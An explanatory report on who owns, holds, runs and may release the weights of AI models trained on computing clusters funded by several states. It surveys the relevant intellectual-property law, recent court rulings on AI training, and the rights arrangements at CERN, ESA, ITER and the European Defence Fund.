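# Who Controls AI Models Trained on Computing Clusters Funded by Several States

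## What is there to control in a jointly trained model?

Developers train the largest artificial intelligence models on computing clusters, buildings full of specialised processors wired together so that thousands of them can work on one calculation. Companies own most of these clusters, but some belong to groups of states. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which 39 states buy supercomputers together, has a budget of 8.2 billion euros, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, a French news report. States pool their resources mainly because of the cost. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American technology companies are expected to make more than 700 billion dollars of capital investments in 2026, while the European Union hopes to raise 30 billion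 euros, mostly from private sources, for up to seven large AI data centres.

Some proposals would have states train one advanced model together as well as share a computing cluster. Someone must then decide who owns the model, who keeps it, who may use it and who may give it away. A treaty that promises only "joint control" leaves these questions open. A model comes with several assets that partners can copy, withhold or lose separately, and control over any one of them includes several different powers.

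Suppose that states A, B and C jointly fund a computing cluster, with A paying 50 per cent of the cost, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. The cluster is in A, and a company from A runs it and uses it to train a language model with a trillion parameters. A, B and C are the funding states, A is also the host state, and the company is the operator.

### From training run to weights

A language model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. The adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, start out random. During training, the operator's software feeds in text and compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have improved the prediction, and shifts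 the weight a little that way. After trillions of tokens the operator stops, and the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model on new input is called inference. The operator pays for training once, but the cost of inference grows with use.

A model's weights contain nearly everything that the money spent on its training run bought. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes the weights from the model's training data and code. It gives the weights the most attention because producing them is very resource-intensive and because anyone who has them can adapt the model to new purposes. The weights and some fairly modest code are enough to run the model.

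The parameters of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in about 27 minutes.

Making the weights takes far longer. In November 2026 EUROPA, a consortium of the Italian company Domyn and two German research institutes, described trial runs of a 952-billion-parameter model on JUPITER, a EuroHPC supercomputer in the German town of Jülich. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports a speed of about 1,300 tokens per second on each of 384 processors, or some 43 billion tokens a day in total. At that speed, training on ten trillion tokens (an assumed round figure) would take around 230 days without a break. Using more processors would reduce the time but not the total cost.

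A state that left with a copy of the weights could start using them on a few dozen processors, far fewer than the original cluster has. Each JUPITER processor has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 21 of them can hold the two terabytes of weights, and 24 leave a little memory for running the model. A service for a whole country would need many more.

The cluster cannot leave A, but the weights can be copied elsewhere in under half an hour, leaving the original in place. The operator could therefore lock C out of the model, or a rival could obtain a copy, and all three partners would lose exclusivity. Giving C its own copy protects it against being locked out, but creates another place from which a rival could take the weights.

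### What a partner could still use without the weights

If A orders the operator to cut C off on the day training ends, what C has left depends on which of the other assets it can access.

The most valuable thing for C to copy would be an intermediate checkpoint, a snapshot that the operator saves during the run in case something breaks. A late checkpoint is a working model, perhaps a little worse than the final one. If the snapshot also includes the values that the training software tracks for each weight, C could continue training elsewhere. With AdamW, a common training method, such a snapshot takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes in all, and the same line can transfer it in two hours and 40 minutes. A treaty that protects only "the final model" would therefore provide little protection.

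A jointly trained model can also have descendants, made by fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning means training the finished model a bit further on a small, specialised set of examples, such as medical records in C's language. This usually produces a complete set of weights, so if C has a fine-tuned copy, it has the model for most purposes. (Some methods store only the changes, which are useless without the original.) In distillation, the developer collects a large model's outputs and trains a smaller model to imitate them. C would need only permission to query the model, though the result would probably be weaker. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, would make distillation the normal way of sharing. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* sketches a joint civilian project called "CERN for AI", whose members develop the most capable systems under tight security and distribute distilled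 versions around the world.

Together, the training code and data would let C repeat the run, and as Özcan and colleagues point out, nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without them. But C would need another cluster and would pay the whole cost again. The data might also have other uses, and anything C contributed, such as a national archive, probably stays C's under most sensible agreements. Lawyers call such contributions background IP, meaning intellectual property that a partner held before the project. Results are everything the project itself produces, including weights, code and know-how.

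Algorithmic know-how is the hardest asset to value. It consists of the settings that worked, the ones that failed, and the tricks that keep a long run from collapsing, and much of it is in people's heads. The EUROPA trials are a rare case in which its effect was measured. Simpson reports that the team increased speed from 90 to 1,300 tokens per second per processor by changing the software and the way work moves between chips. A team without this know-how would have needed fourteen times as many processors of the same type to reach the same overall speed. EUROPA published its main changes, but a commercial developer would more likely keep them as trade secrets, meaning information that the law protects because it is secret, valuable because of its secrecy, and reasonably guarded.

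Company heads disagree about how scarce this knowledge is. When his consortium won its computing time, Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said that the expertise and infrastructure mattered even more than the model, according to Domyn (2026). Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, says that know-how in model training "has become widely accessible", as quoted in ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*. Both have something to sell, and they are talking about models of very different sizes. OVHcloud's has 7 billion parameters, while Domyn's is to have more than 400 billion. At the scale of A, B and C's project, Sharka is probably closer to right. C would then be wise to insist on sending its own engineers to the cluster, since A cannot take back what they have learned. Sending them also creates a security risk. Brundage suggests testing a system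 in which staff learn only separate parts of the project's algorithmic secrets, so that one leaker or defector gives away less, though he worries that too much of this separation could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. C's engineers would also learn less under such a system.

### The powers that "control" lumps together

Even over the weights alone, "control" can mean at least seven things, and different parties can have each of them.

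| Power | What it allows | Who might have it in the case of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Claim the weights in law and sue over them | A joint body set up by treaty |
| Hold | Keep a copy; this is custody | The operator, on its machines in A |
| Run | Put questions to the model and use the answers | Ministries and firms in all three states, over a network |
| Modify | Fine-tune the model, add safeguards or strip them out | B, which adapts it for its hospitals |
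| License | Permit others to use it, on terms and for a fee | A sales agency in C |
| Release | Publish the weights for anyone to download | The three states, by unanimous vote |
| Switch off | Stop the model from running | A, through its authority over the site |

This division is contrived, but real ones come close. OVHcloud trained its model on JUPITER and other European supercomputers, so public money paid for at least some of the processors. The company then chose the licence and put the weights on Hugging Face, an online library of models. ITPro reports that the search engine Qwant, which neither paid for nor trained the model, already runs it. The French developer Mistral divides control more finely with its Mistral Large 4. According to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026), users may download, host and modify the model, but they need a commercial licence from Mistral before they sell access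 to it.

A party with none of the other powers over a model may still be able to switch it off. Export control lets a state require a licence before goods, software or technology pass to foreigners. In June 2026 the American government used it to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order, as Brookings recounts. The government did not own the weights or need a copy of them.

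The seven powers are not equally robust. Anyone with a readable copy and some processors can run, modify and release the model, even if the contract forbids it. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's openly published models, which were allegedly put to Chinese military use although Meta's licence terms forbade it. A legal owner without custody has only a legal claim, and its value depends on whether a court can enforce it against the holder. Open release weakens control further, because no partner can then switch the model off everywhere or sell exclusive access to it. Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove a model's safeguards through cheap further training.

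B might also hold the model without being able to run it, for example if it keeps an encrypted backup but has no key. Under a cryptographic method called a threshold scheme, any two of the three states could recover the key together, while one alone would learn nothing about it. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a chip, is meant to let the operator run a model without being able to read its weights.

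No treaty can list every case in advance. It might leave open who may use the checkpoint from the ninth week, or whether B's fine-tuned version may go to a state outside the project. The power to decide whatever the agreement left open is called residual control, and if nobody assigns it, it will tend to end up where the files are. In this example, the operator's engineers have the passwords and A's police can enter the building, so leaving residual control unassigned favours A, although half the money came from B and C.

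### Shared machines and shared models

The term "joint cluster" covers two different arrangements. In one, which EuroHPC uses, the states share a machine and allot time on it to many users, each with their own project. When Canada joined in 2026, its researchers and businesses gained the right to apply for time on JUPITER, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Simpson describes JUPITER as research infrastructure that hundreds of projects share, and adds that developers usually train models of EUROPA's size on clusters they operate themselves or rent for exclusive use.

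The other arrangement is a dedicated project that trains one model, or one line of models, for its members. Brundage proposes a project of this type.

The difference matters because states can divide machine time but not a model's weights. If A, B and C share a machine, they can split its hours 50, 30 and 20 percent, and each country's researchers can keep whatever they train. The funding states may never need to agree about any particular model. A dedicated project produces one set of weights, and C can't use a fifth of it. C needs either the whole file or a dependable right to run it on someone else's machine, and its 20 percent share doesn't determine which. The hard questions about custody, release and exit arise mostly in dedicated projects.

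EUROPA falls between the two. It runs on a shared machine, but the European Commission picked it as the sole winner of a competition and granted it up to 2.5 per cent of all EuroHPC capacity for one year, according to Domyn. The Commission also decided before training began that the model will be openly available, as Pala (2026) reports in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*. Open release avoids a dispute over who holds the model, since everyone can have a copy, but it suits only funders who accept that their rivals will have one too.

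### Has a jointly funded cluster trained a frontier model?

As of mid-November 2026, there is no public sign that states have jointly trained a frontier model (one at or near the best that exists), either in Europe or under any pact among middle powers. This does not rule out a project elsewhere, especially a secret one.

The finished models from shared European machines have far fewer than a trillion parameters. OVHcloud's has 7 billion. OpenEuroLLM, a multinational project that works across several European supercomputers and publishes its data and code, lists a model with 9 billion and describes a training run for one with 32 billion. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of capability, however.

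EUROPA is the nearest candidate. Its trials show that JUPITER can process training text for a model of almost a trillion parameters at a workable speed, which many had thought infeasible on a shared public machine. They do not yet show that the resulting model will be good. By the arithmetic above, one group of 384 processors would need about 230 days of the one-year grant to process ten trillion tokens, assuming no breakdowns or failed attempts. The team could shorten that by running more processors at once.

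Europe has a trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4, which IO+ calls a frontier model, but Mistral trained it on 3,800 processors in its own data centres. Larger public machines are coming. EuroHPC's second system in JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The seven large data centres were still at the tender stage in the autumn of 2026.

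Dedicated projects have not got even that far, and no group of states has yet had to decide who gets the weights file of a finished frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged that its plan had no direct precedent. Ten months later, Brookings still listed major shared training runs among the things that middle powers could do, and described their actual assets as fragmented across national projects.

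## Does the law let anyone own model weights?

No legislature in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States has created a property right for model weights. Anyone who claims to own them must rely on rights designed for books, databases, inventions and business secrets, most of which fit weights poorly. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a developer has copyright in its own weights, so parts of this table are inferences from cases about other things.

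| Right | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Probably not, for lack of a human author | Perhaps, under a rule on computer-generated works | Probably not, for lack of a human author |
| Database right | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | No such right |
| Patent | Not for the file; perhaps for a training method | Same as the EU | Same, with a strict rule against abstract ideas |
| Trade secret | Yes, while the weights stay secret and guarded | Yes, on the same test | Yes, on a similar test |
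| Contract | Yes, but only against those who agreed | Same | Same, though copyright law displaces some claims |

### Copyright and the missing author

Copyright protects a work because a person made creative choices in it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, asks whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, and it does not count choices that follow purely from a technical purpose. In the model that states A, B and C paid for, engineers choose the data, the design and the training settings, but the training software sets the value of every one of the trillion weights.

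The case for copyright in model weights is weaker than the case for photographs, although a developer could point out that a photographer doesn't choose each pixel either. A photographer frames the scene and has some idea of how the picture will look. Engineers cannot foresee the weights, and they choose between training runs by test scores. Copyright is much easier to claim in the training code, at least where people wrote it.

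In the leading US case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in an image that his system had generated by itself. The US Copyright Office refuses to register purely AI-generated works, and the Supreme Court left that position standing in March 2026 when it declined to hear Thaler's case (Mills 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Weights come from a training procedure rather than a finished AI system, but they also have no human author. Companies sometimes claim copyright in weights anyway. After Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice against a program for downloading it. The episode produced no ruling on whether the claim was valid.

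British law has a rule that might fill the gap. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary work with no human author is whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation. The right lasts 50 years. A court would still have to accept that a file of numbers is a literary work and that it is original. Originality is hard to show for a work with no human author, because judges define it by an author's intellectual effort. The court would also have to choose an owner. The operator launched the run, A provided the site, and B and C paid half the cost, so each could argue that it made the arrangements. The British government also raised the option of abolishing the rule in a consultation that opened in December 2024, so the partners would be unwise to base a treaty on it.

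### Databases and patents

The EU's database right requires no creativity, only a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database, and it lasts 15 years. Model weights fit it poorly, even though training takes a substantial investment. A database consists of independent items that a user can look up one by one, and a single weight means nothing apart from the others. In 2004 the Court of Justice also held, in a dispute over lists of runners in horse races, that only money spent collecting existing data counts, not money spent creating data. Training creates the weights rather than collecting them. A national archive that C contributes is a better candidate, so C may hold a database right in the training material while nobody holds one in the model. Britain kept a similar right when it left the EU.

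Patent law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" in Europe and Britain, and abstract ideas in the United States. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), an American appeals court rejected patents that merely applied known machine-learning methods to a new kind of data. The operator might still patent a new training method that solves a technical problem, but it is doubtful whether the patent would cover the weights the method produces. European law extends a patent on a process to its direct product, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2012 that encoded video data could be such a product. An American court held in 2003 that the corresponding US rule covers only physical goods.

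Another drawback of patents is that the applicant must publish how the invention works. Abecassis and colleagues observe that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets because they don't want to reveal crucial technical information.

### Why developers rely on secrecy

Trade-secret law does not require an author or an invention. Under a 2016 EU directive, information qualifies if people in the field do not generally know it and cannot readily get it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Britain uses the same test, and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has a close equivalent. The weights of a closed model easily meet the first two conditions. The developer doesn't have to register anything, and the protection has no fixed end date.

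Trade-secret protection is narrower than ownership. The developer can act against someone who steals the weights, breaks a promise to keep them secret, or uses a copy that they know, or have reason to know, was stolen. It can't stop a rival from independently training an equally good model. EU law also lets people study a product they obtained lawfully, unless a contract forbids it. A customer who distils the model through permitted queries may therefore not be breaking trade-secret law, and the operator would need to prohibit distillation by contract.

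The third condition, reasonable steps to protect the secret, is the hardest for a joint project to meet. Courts consider how valuable the secret is, what the holder could afford and what similar businesses normally do, but they don't require perfect security. For the weights of a frontier model, a judge would probably expect encryption, access limited to named people, logs of who copied what, and confidentiality agreements that identify the secret. Vague confidentiality clauses are risky. In 2024 Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to enforce one that required a former employee to keep all internal matters secret forever, and it found that the employer had not shown adequate protective measures.

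*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), an American case about printing presses, resembles the situation of several custodians. Rockwell had lent drawings of its spare parts to outside machine shops. The shops signed confidentiality agreements, but Rockwell often let them keep the drawings after the job, and a competitor ended up with 100 of them. The trial judge threw the case out because he found Rockwell had been too careless. The appeals court revived it, reasoning that Rockwell had a business purpose for sharing the drawings and that a jury should weigh the cost of tighter control against the added protection.

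Suppose the operator keeps the weights in a well-guarded facility and A, B and C each take a copy. Four organisations then have the file, each with its own staff and contractors, and the ministries among them are also subject to freedom-of-information laws. A thief who got his copy from the operator can argue that C left the same file on a poorly protected server, so the partners did not reasonably guard the secret. The argument may well fail, since a lapse by one custodian does not make the weights generally known. But the operator would have to defend four sets of precautions in court, relying on other organisations' records for three of them. This would be much easier if the partners had a common security standard and the right to inspect one another.

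C may also have no right to sue. The EU directive lets whoever lawfully controls the secret bring a claim, so if the operator has the only copy, C may have paid 20 per cent of the cost without being a holder. The American act defines the owner as someone with title or a licence, which C could obtain by contract without holding a copy. The reverse problem arose in *Advanced Fluid Systems v. Huber* (2020), in which a contractor had designed a hydraulic system for a rocket launch site under a contract that gave ownership to a public authority in Virginia. A federal appeals court let the contractor sue over the theft of its designs because the state law that applied required only lawful possession. A funding state and an operator might therefore both be able to sue, but the partners shouldn't leave that for a judge to decide.

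Releasing the weights openly ends their secrecy for everyone, even if C does so against the wishes of A and B. Those two could claim damages from C, but no court order would make the weights secret again once thousands of people had downloaded them.

### What a contract can and cannot add

A contract can restrict the use of something that nobody owns. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2015, after Ryanair sued a website that had copied its flight data. The court held that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, EU database law does not limit the terms its maker may impose on users. A joint project could make everyone who receives the weights promise not to copy them, distil them or pass them on, and could set a fixed penalty for each breach.

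The weakness of a contract is that it binds only the people who agreed to it. If B's contractor gives the file to a stranger, B can sue the contractor but has at most a trade-secret claim against the stranger. After an open release, B doesn't have even that claim. Someone who gets published weights from a third party without accepting the licence may be free to ignore it, unless copyright protects the weights. This is one reason Meta's ban on military use of its published models was bound to be hard to enforce.

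### Joint ownership without an agreement

Abecassis and colleagues argue that any partnership agreement must provide for sharing what the partners develop together, including industrial secrets. A treaty might deal with this in one sentence, such as "the partners own the model jointly". National default rules would then determine what each co-owner may do alone, and these rules differ sharply. If the treaty lacked even that sentence, the rights would probably belong to the operator at first, because paying for work does not usually make the payer its owner.

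If the weights do carry copyright, American law lets each co-owner use the work and grant non-exclusive licences without asking the others, as long as it shares the profits. C could license the model to a cloud company in a fourth state as soon as training ends. If C charged 100 million euros and ownership shares matched funding shares, it would owe A 50 million and B 30 million, but neither could stop the deal. A and B would also struggle to sell exclusive access, because buyers would know that C could license a competitor. The American rule for jointly owned patents would let C keep the whole 100 million.

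British copyright law requires the consent of every co-owner. C, with its 20 per cent, could block every licence. B could not fine-tune its own copy for its hospitals without permission from A and C, because fine-tuning involves copying. C might use this veto for good reasons, such as a safety concern, or to hold out for more money.

Either rule can surprise a partner used to the other. Both could apply to the same model, since courts often apply the law of the country where someone claims the right. C might then be able to license the model without consent in the United States but need unanimous consent in Britain.

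Joint holders are in a worse position with trade secrets, which matter most here, because neither the EU directive nor the American act specifies what one holder may do without the others. C may be within its rights to show the weights to a company without a confidentiality agreement, yet doing so could damage a secret that belongs equally to A and B. Partners can replace all these defaults with treaty clauses, as multinational research bodies do.

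### Do the weights contain other people's works?

People outside the project may have claims too. A songwriter does not own the weights of a model that has memorised their lyrics, but may be able to stop others from copying those weights. In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions on this point within a week.

In the Munich case, GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. Very simple prompts, such as a question about the refrain of a named song, made the model reproduce them, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November that the texts were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, so the model had to contain them. OpenAI objected that GEMA had not identified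 any specific data in the model that made up a song, but the court did not require this. It left open how memorisation works and found it sufficient that the lyrics are "reproducibly fixed" in the parameters, in passages translated by Taylor Wessing (2025). EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court applied it to the preparation of training data but not to the training of the model itself, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*.

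In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's photographs. Stability did not deny copying them, but its witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers outside the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty then dropped its claim about training. Getty still claimed secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies. IRIS Merlin notes that this claim required the model to be both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and Stability to know or have reason to believe that it was an infringing copy. The High Court rejected the claim because the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy", according to the judgment quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

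The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* treats the two rulings as a direct contradiction, and they do disagree about the nature of weights. The Munich judges asked whether a protected work could be extracted from the file, while the London judge saw only patterns learned from the pictures. But the evidence also differed. GEMA could show that the model reproduced its lyrics almost word for word, whereas the London ruling rests on a finding that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's photographs. If a language model reproduced whole songs, a British court might find that it stored a copy without departing from the Getty decision.

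Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed the German ruling, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to centre on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. The highest court had still not ruled at the end of July 2026, according to the Swiss news report *Deutsches Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (cash.ch). The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 and said that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of anything, if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright (*Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*). Getty took this argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according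 to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Court of Justice could settle the question for the whole EU, but it may not do so soon. Its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's news articles. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it reject the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he nevertheless concludes that training involves copying but that the mining exception generally permits it. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), the main conditions are that the developer had lawful access to the works and that the rightsholder had not opted out. Szpunar's opinion is more favorable to developers than the Munich ruling,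 but it does not bind the court.

American judges have mostly considered whether training is fair use, a general defence in US copyright law. Two trial courts accepted the defence for language models in 2025, on the facts before them. An appeals court rejected it for a legal search tool in 2026 but expressly did not decide the question for generative AI, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). Taylor Wessing points out that one of the two trial rulings, *Kadrey v. Meta*, does not analyse whether weights are copies. The US Copyright Office came closer to the Munich position in a draft report of May 2025, which said that whether weights are copies depends on whether the model has memorised substantial protected expression.

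### Copying the model to a partner state

If A's law permits the training and A sends B a copy of the finished weights, the copy may still infringe in B if B is Germany. On 31 July 2026 the same Munich chamber ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Suno had trained in the United States, but its models were on servers in Germany. The court found that the models contained six well-known songs and held that this was unlawful copying in Germany, as DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reports. It also examined the American training under American law and found that it was not fair use. A special German statute let the court do this because GEMA is a collecting society. The judgment was not final when the court announced it.

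If B is the United Kingdom, the copy is safer for now. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* reads the High Court's ruling as allowing a company to import a model trained abroad as long as the weights store no copies of the claimant's works. If Getty were to win its appeal, where the weights are stored would matter a great deal. Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters the UK, while the web version runs on foreign servers and would presumably be unaffected. B could then query the model in A but might not be allowed its own copy, so it would lose its protection against being locked out.

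Keeping the weights in A would not solve the problem everywhere. In the Suno case, the court treated the songs that came out in Germany as separate infringements. The Delhi High Court went further in July 2026, in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. It declined to restrain OpenAI for the time being, but it refused to give up jurisdiction just because the servers were abroad. Its reason, quoted in Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), was that developers could otherwise evade Indian law by moving the last step overseas. OpenAI appealed in November, according to Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India's Copyright Law* (2026).

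A sensible agreement would therefore settle who pays if a court in B orders B to stop using its copy, since the operator in A chose the training data. It should also cover material the partners contribute. If C supplies a text archive whose copyright it holds, and the model memorises parts of it, C could leave the project and then sue B for keeping the weights, at least in a country whose courts follow the Munich ruling. C's licence should therefore cover any parts of the archive that end up in the finished model, and it should continue after C leaves.

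## How do multinational research bodies divide the rights in their results?

European states have paid jointly for research since the 1950s, and their agreements settle many of the questions that national law leaves open for A, B and C. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, publishes its results. The European Space Agency (ESA) lets companies own what they develop for it, and secures rights of use for itself and its members. ITER is a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Each of its seven members, which include the United States, China and Russia, gets licences to what the others develop for it. The European Defence Fund pays companies for military research and development. The companies own the results, but the fund's rules are meant to prevent states outside the scheme from controlling them.

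### Publishing everything

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the laboratory from military work and requires its results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". It has no clause on who owns the results, presumably because nobody expected them to have commercial value.

CERN has filled that gap with later policies. It generally owns what its staff invent. The universities that run experiments there own their staff's inventions and let the other participants use them for the experiment. CERN patents some inventions and licenses them to companies, which doesn't conflict with the duty to publish because patent applications become public. It releases much of its software under open licences. In April 1993 it put the software of the World Wide Web into the public domain, giving up all its rights in the code. Under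 a 2020 policy, the experiments at CERN's largest accelerator start releasing research-quality data only about five years after a period of data collection ends.

If A, B and C adopted the Convention's rule, their laboratory would have to publish the model without a vote by the partners. Every member must accept an amendment to the Convention in writing. So if A and B concluded that the model was too dangerous to publish, C could force publication by refusing to amend the rule, although partners usually want a veto in order to stop a release. The Convention's security exception covers information that a member state holds, but not the laboratory's own results.

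A and B might reply that publishing a paper about the model, or letting anyone query it on a website, makes the results generally available even if the weights are not released, and the wording allows that reading. If the Council, where each member has one vote, could not broker a settlement, the dispute would go to the International Court of Justice. A treaty for a joint model could avoid this dispute by stating whether "results" includes weights.

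A state that leaves CERN keeps only what is already available to everyone else. If CERN were later dissolved, the remaining members would share any surplus in proportion to what they had paid, and the state that left would get nothing. New members must pay a special contribution towards equipment the others have already bought.

In an article by CERN, Rolf Heuer, a former Director-General, said the commitment to make all work public had made the laboratory more attractive. Some people who want to copy CERN for artificial intelligence pay less attention to this commitment. Hoos and Irgens, who chair a confederation of European AI laboratories, list six features behind CERN's success, including funding by treaty and independence from industry, but neither publication nor intellectual property is among them. Brundage's "CERN for AI" would reverse the Convention's rule by keeping the strongest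 models under tight security. A funding state can therefore learn almost nothing from the name about whether it would get the weights.

### Leaving ownership with the contractor

ESA pays companies to build most of its hardware, and "as a general rule the contractor will own all IP" from the work, according to ESA's *Fully Funded Contracts (Part II A)*. Exceptions can apply if the contractor fails to register a right, abandons it or doesn't exploit it. The contractor also owns the IP when ESA pays only part of the cost. *Partly Funded Contracts Part II B* explains that ESA then can't demand the rights just because the contractor failed to register them.

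ESA's member states get rights to use the results, and these rights used to be more generous. The agency's founding treaty obliges it to secure rights "of access, of disclosure, and of use". Eisermann's *Intellectual property rights* explains that earlier contracts turned this into a free licence for member states, and for people and companies under their jurisdiction, to meet their own needs in space research and applications. The treaty did not require the licence to be free, but ESA offered it free to help the European space industry grow. ESA's first rules on the subject, from 1989, also emphasised free access. The *Rules on Information, Data and Intellectual Property* (2001), which replaced them, still aim to promote access but also cover the use of intellectual property in general.

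ESA's current terms depend on how the results will be used. *Access rights for fully funded contracts* lets the agency use results free of charge for its "own requirements", meaning its space programmes. A participating state pays nothing to use them in an ESA programme and gets favourable conditions for its own public needs. For any other use, it pays the market price, and the contractor can refuse if that use would harm the contractor's legitimate commercial interests.

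Under these terms the operator would own the weights of the joint model. B's hospitals would fall into the middle category, so B would pay 30 per cent of the training cost and then a favourable fee to use the model. A start-up in C would pay the market price, and the operator could refuse it access if the two competed.

When ESA needs more of a product, it must first negotiate with the original contractor. If the price isn't fair or the contractor can't deliver in time, ESA may invite other companies to bid. The original contractor may then have to help its replacement, for reasonable pay.

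A board of member state representatives monitors transfers of technology out of ESA's member states. ESA describes the board as a common procedure that doesn't compete with national export controls. Disputes under the treaty go to arbitration. A state that leaves still owes its share of spending the agency has already committed. Since free use of results depends on taking part in an ESA programme, a former member would probably have to pay for any later use.

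### Licensing every partner

ITER is the closest match to a joint frontier model, because its members are rivals who all want the finished technology. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, has an annex on intellectual property that separates background IP from "generated" IP, which means protectable results.

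In the ITER fusion project, whoever generates a result owns it. The owner may be a member, one of its contractors, or the ITER Organization, the joint body that runs the project and owns whatever its staff create. National law determines whether the member or its contractor holds the right. Under at least one model contract, Fusion for Energy, the European Union's agency for ITER, becomes joint owner with the contractor.

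Ownership matters less than usual because the owner has to license the other members. For publicly funded fusion research, every member gets an "irrevocable, non-exclusive, royalty-free" licence and can pass it on within its own territory. For commercial fusion, the owner must offer the other members terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. For uses outside fusion, the Agreement only encourages the owner to make deals.

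Background IP stays with its owner. If a member builds it into part of the reactor and the project needs it, the others usually get a free licence to use it for public research. Trade secrets are an exception. The ITER Organization may use them to build, run and repair the reactor, but the owner only has to make its "best efforts" to license the secret to another member or sell that member the same item.

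The members must agree unanimously on the rules for licensing outsiders. They may use the technology only for peaceful purposes, and no member has to hand over anything its own export-control laws forbid it to transfer. That last clause would let A override C's licence by passing such a law.

No member could give notice of withdrawal during the first ten years, and the European side, which hosts the reactor, can't withdraw at all. A member that leaves must still pay its share of the construction cost, but it keeps its licences and the obligations attached to them. If members have a dispute, the chair of their Council can try to mediate within 90 days of the request. After that, the case goes to arbitration or another procedure only if both sides agree.

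### Keeping outside states away from the results

Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2021) sets the rules for the European Defence Fund, which has a budget of about 9.5 billion euros for 2021 to 2027. It defines results as any effect of a project, including data, know-how and information, "whether or not it can be protected". The companies and institutes that receive the money own the results they generate. If they can't separate their contributions, they own the results jointly and must agree on their shares.

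In research projects, member states receive a report on the results, which they may use only for their armed forces and their security or intelligence services. If two or more member states jointly hire the recipients to develop the results further, they also get free access to whatever that contract needs. If the EU buys research through public procurement instead of giving a grant, it owns the results, and every member state can get free access by asking in writing. A, B and C could therefore improve their position considerably by buying a training run rather than subsidising one.

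The Fund's rules on outsiders are stricter. Results must not be subject to "any control or restriction" by a state outside the scheme or by a company based in one. A recipient must notify the European Commission before selling research results to such a state or company, or granting it an exclusive licence. If the deal harms European security interests, the Fund gets its money back. For development projects, which take a technology closer to use, the duty to notify covers only transfers of ownership. The regulation leaves decisions about exports to the member states.

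States that helped pay for development projects were unhappy with what they got in return. The Fund covers only up to 20 per cent of a prototype's cost, before bonuses, so governments often pay much of the rest. Eunews (2026) reports that they argued for access as co-funders when the EU revised the rules in 2026. The agreed text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), acknowledges that the old rules gave them too little.

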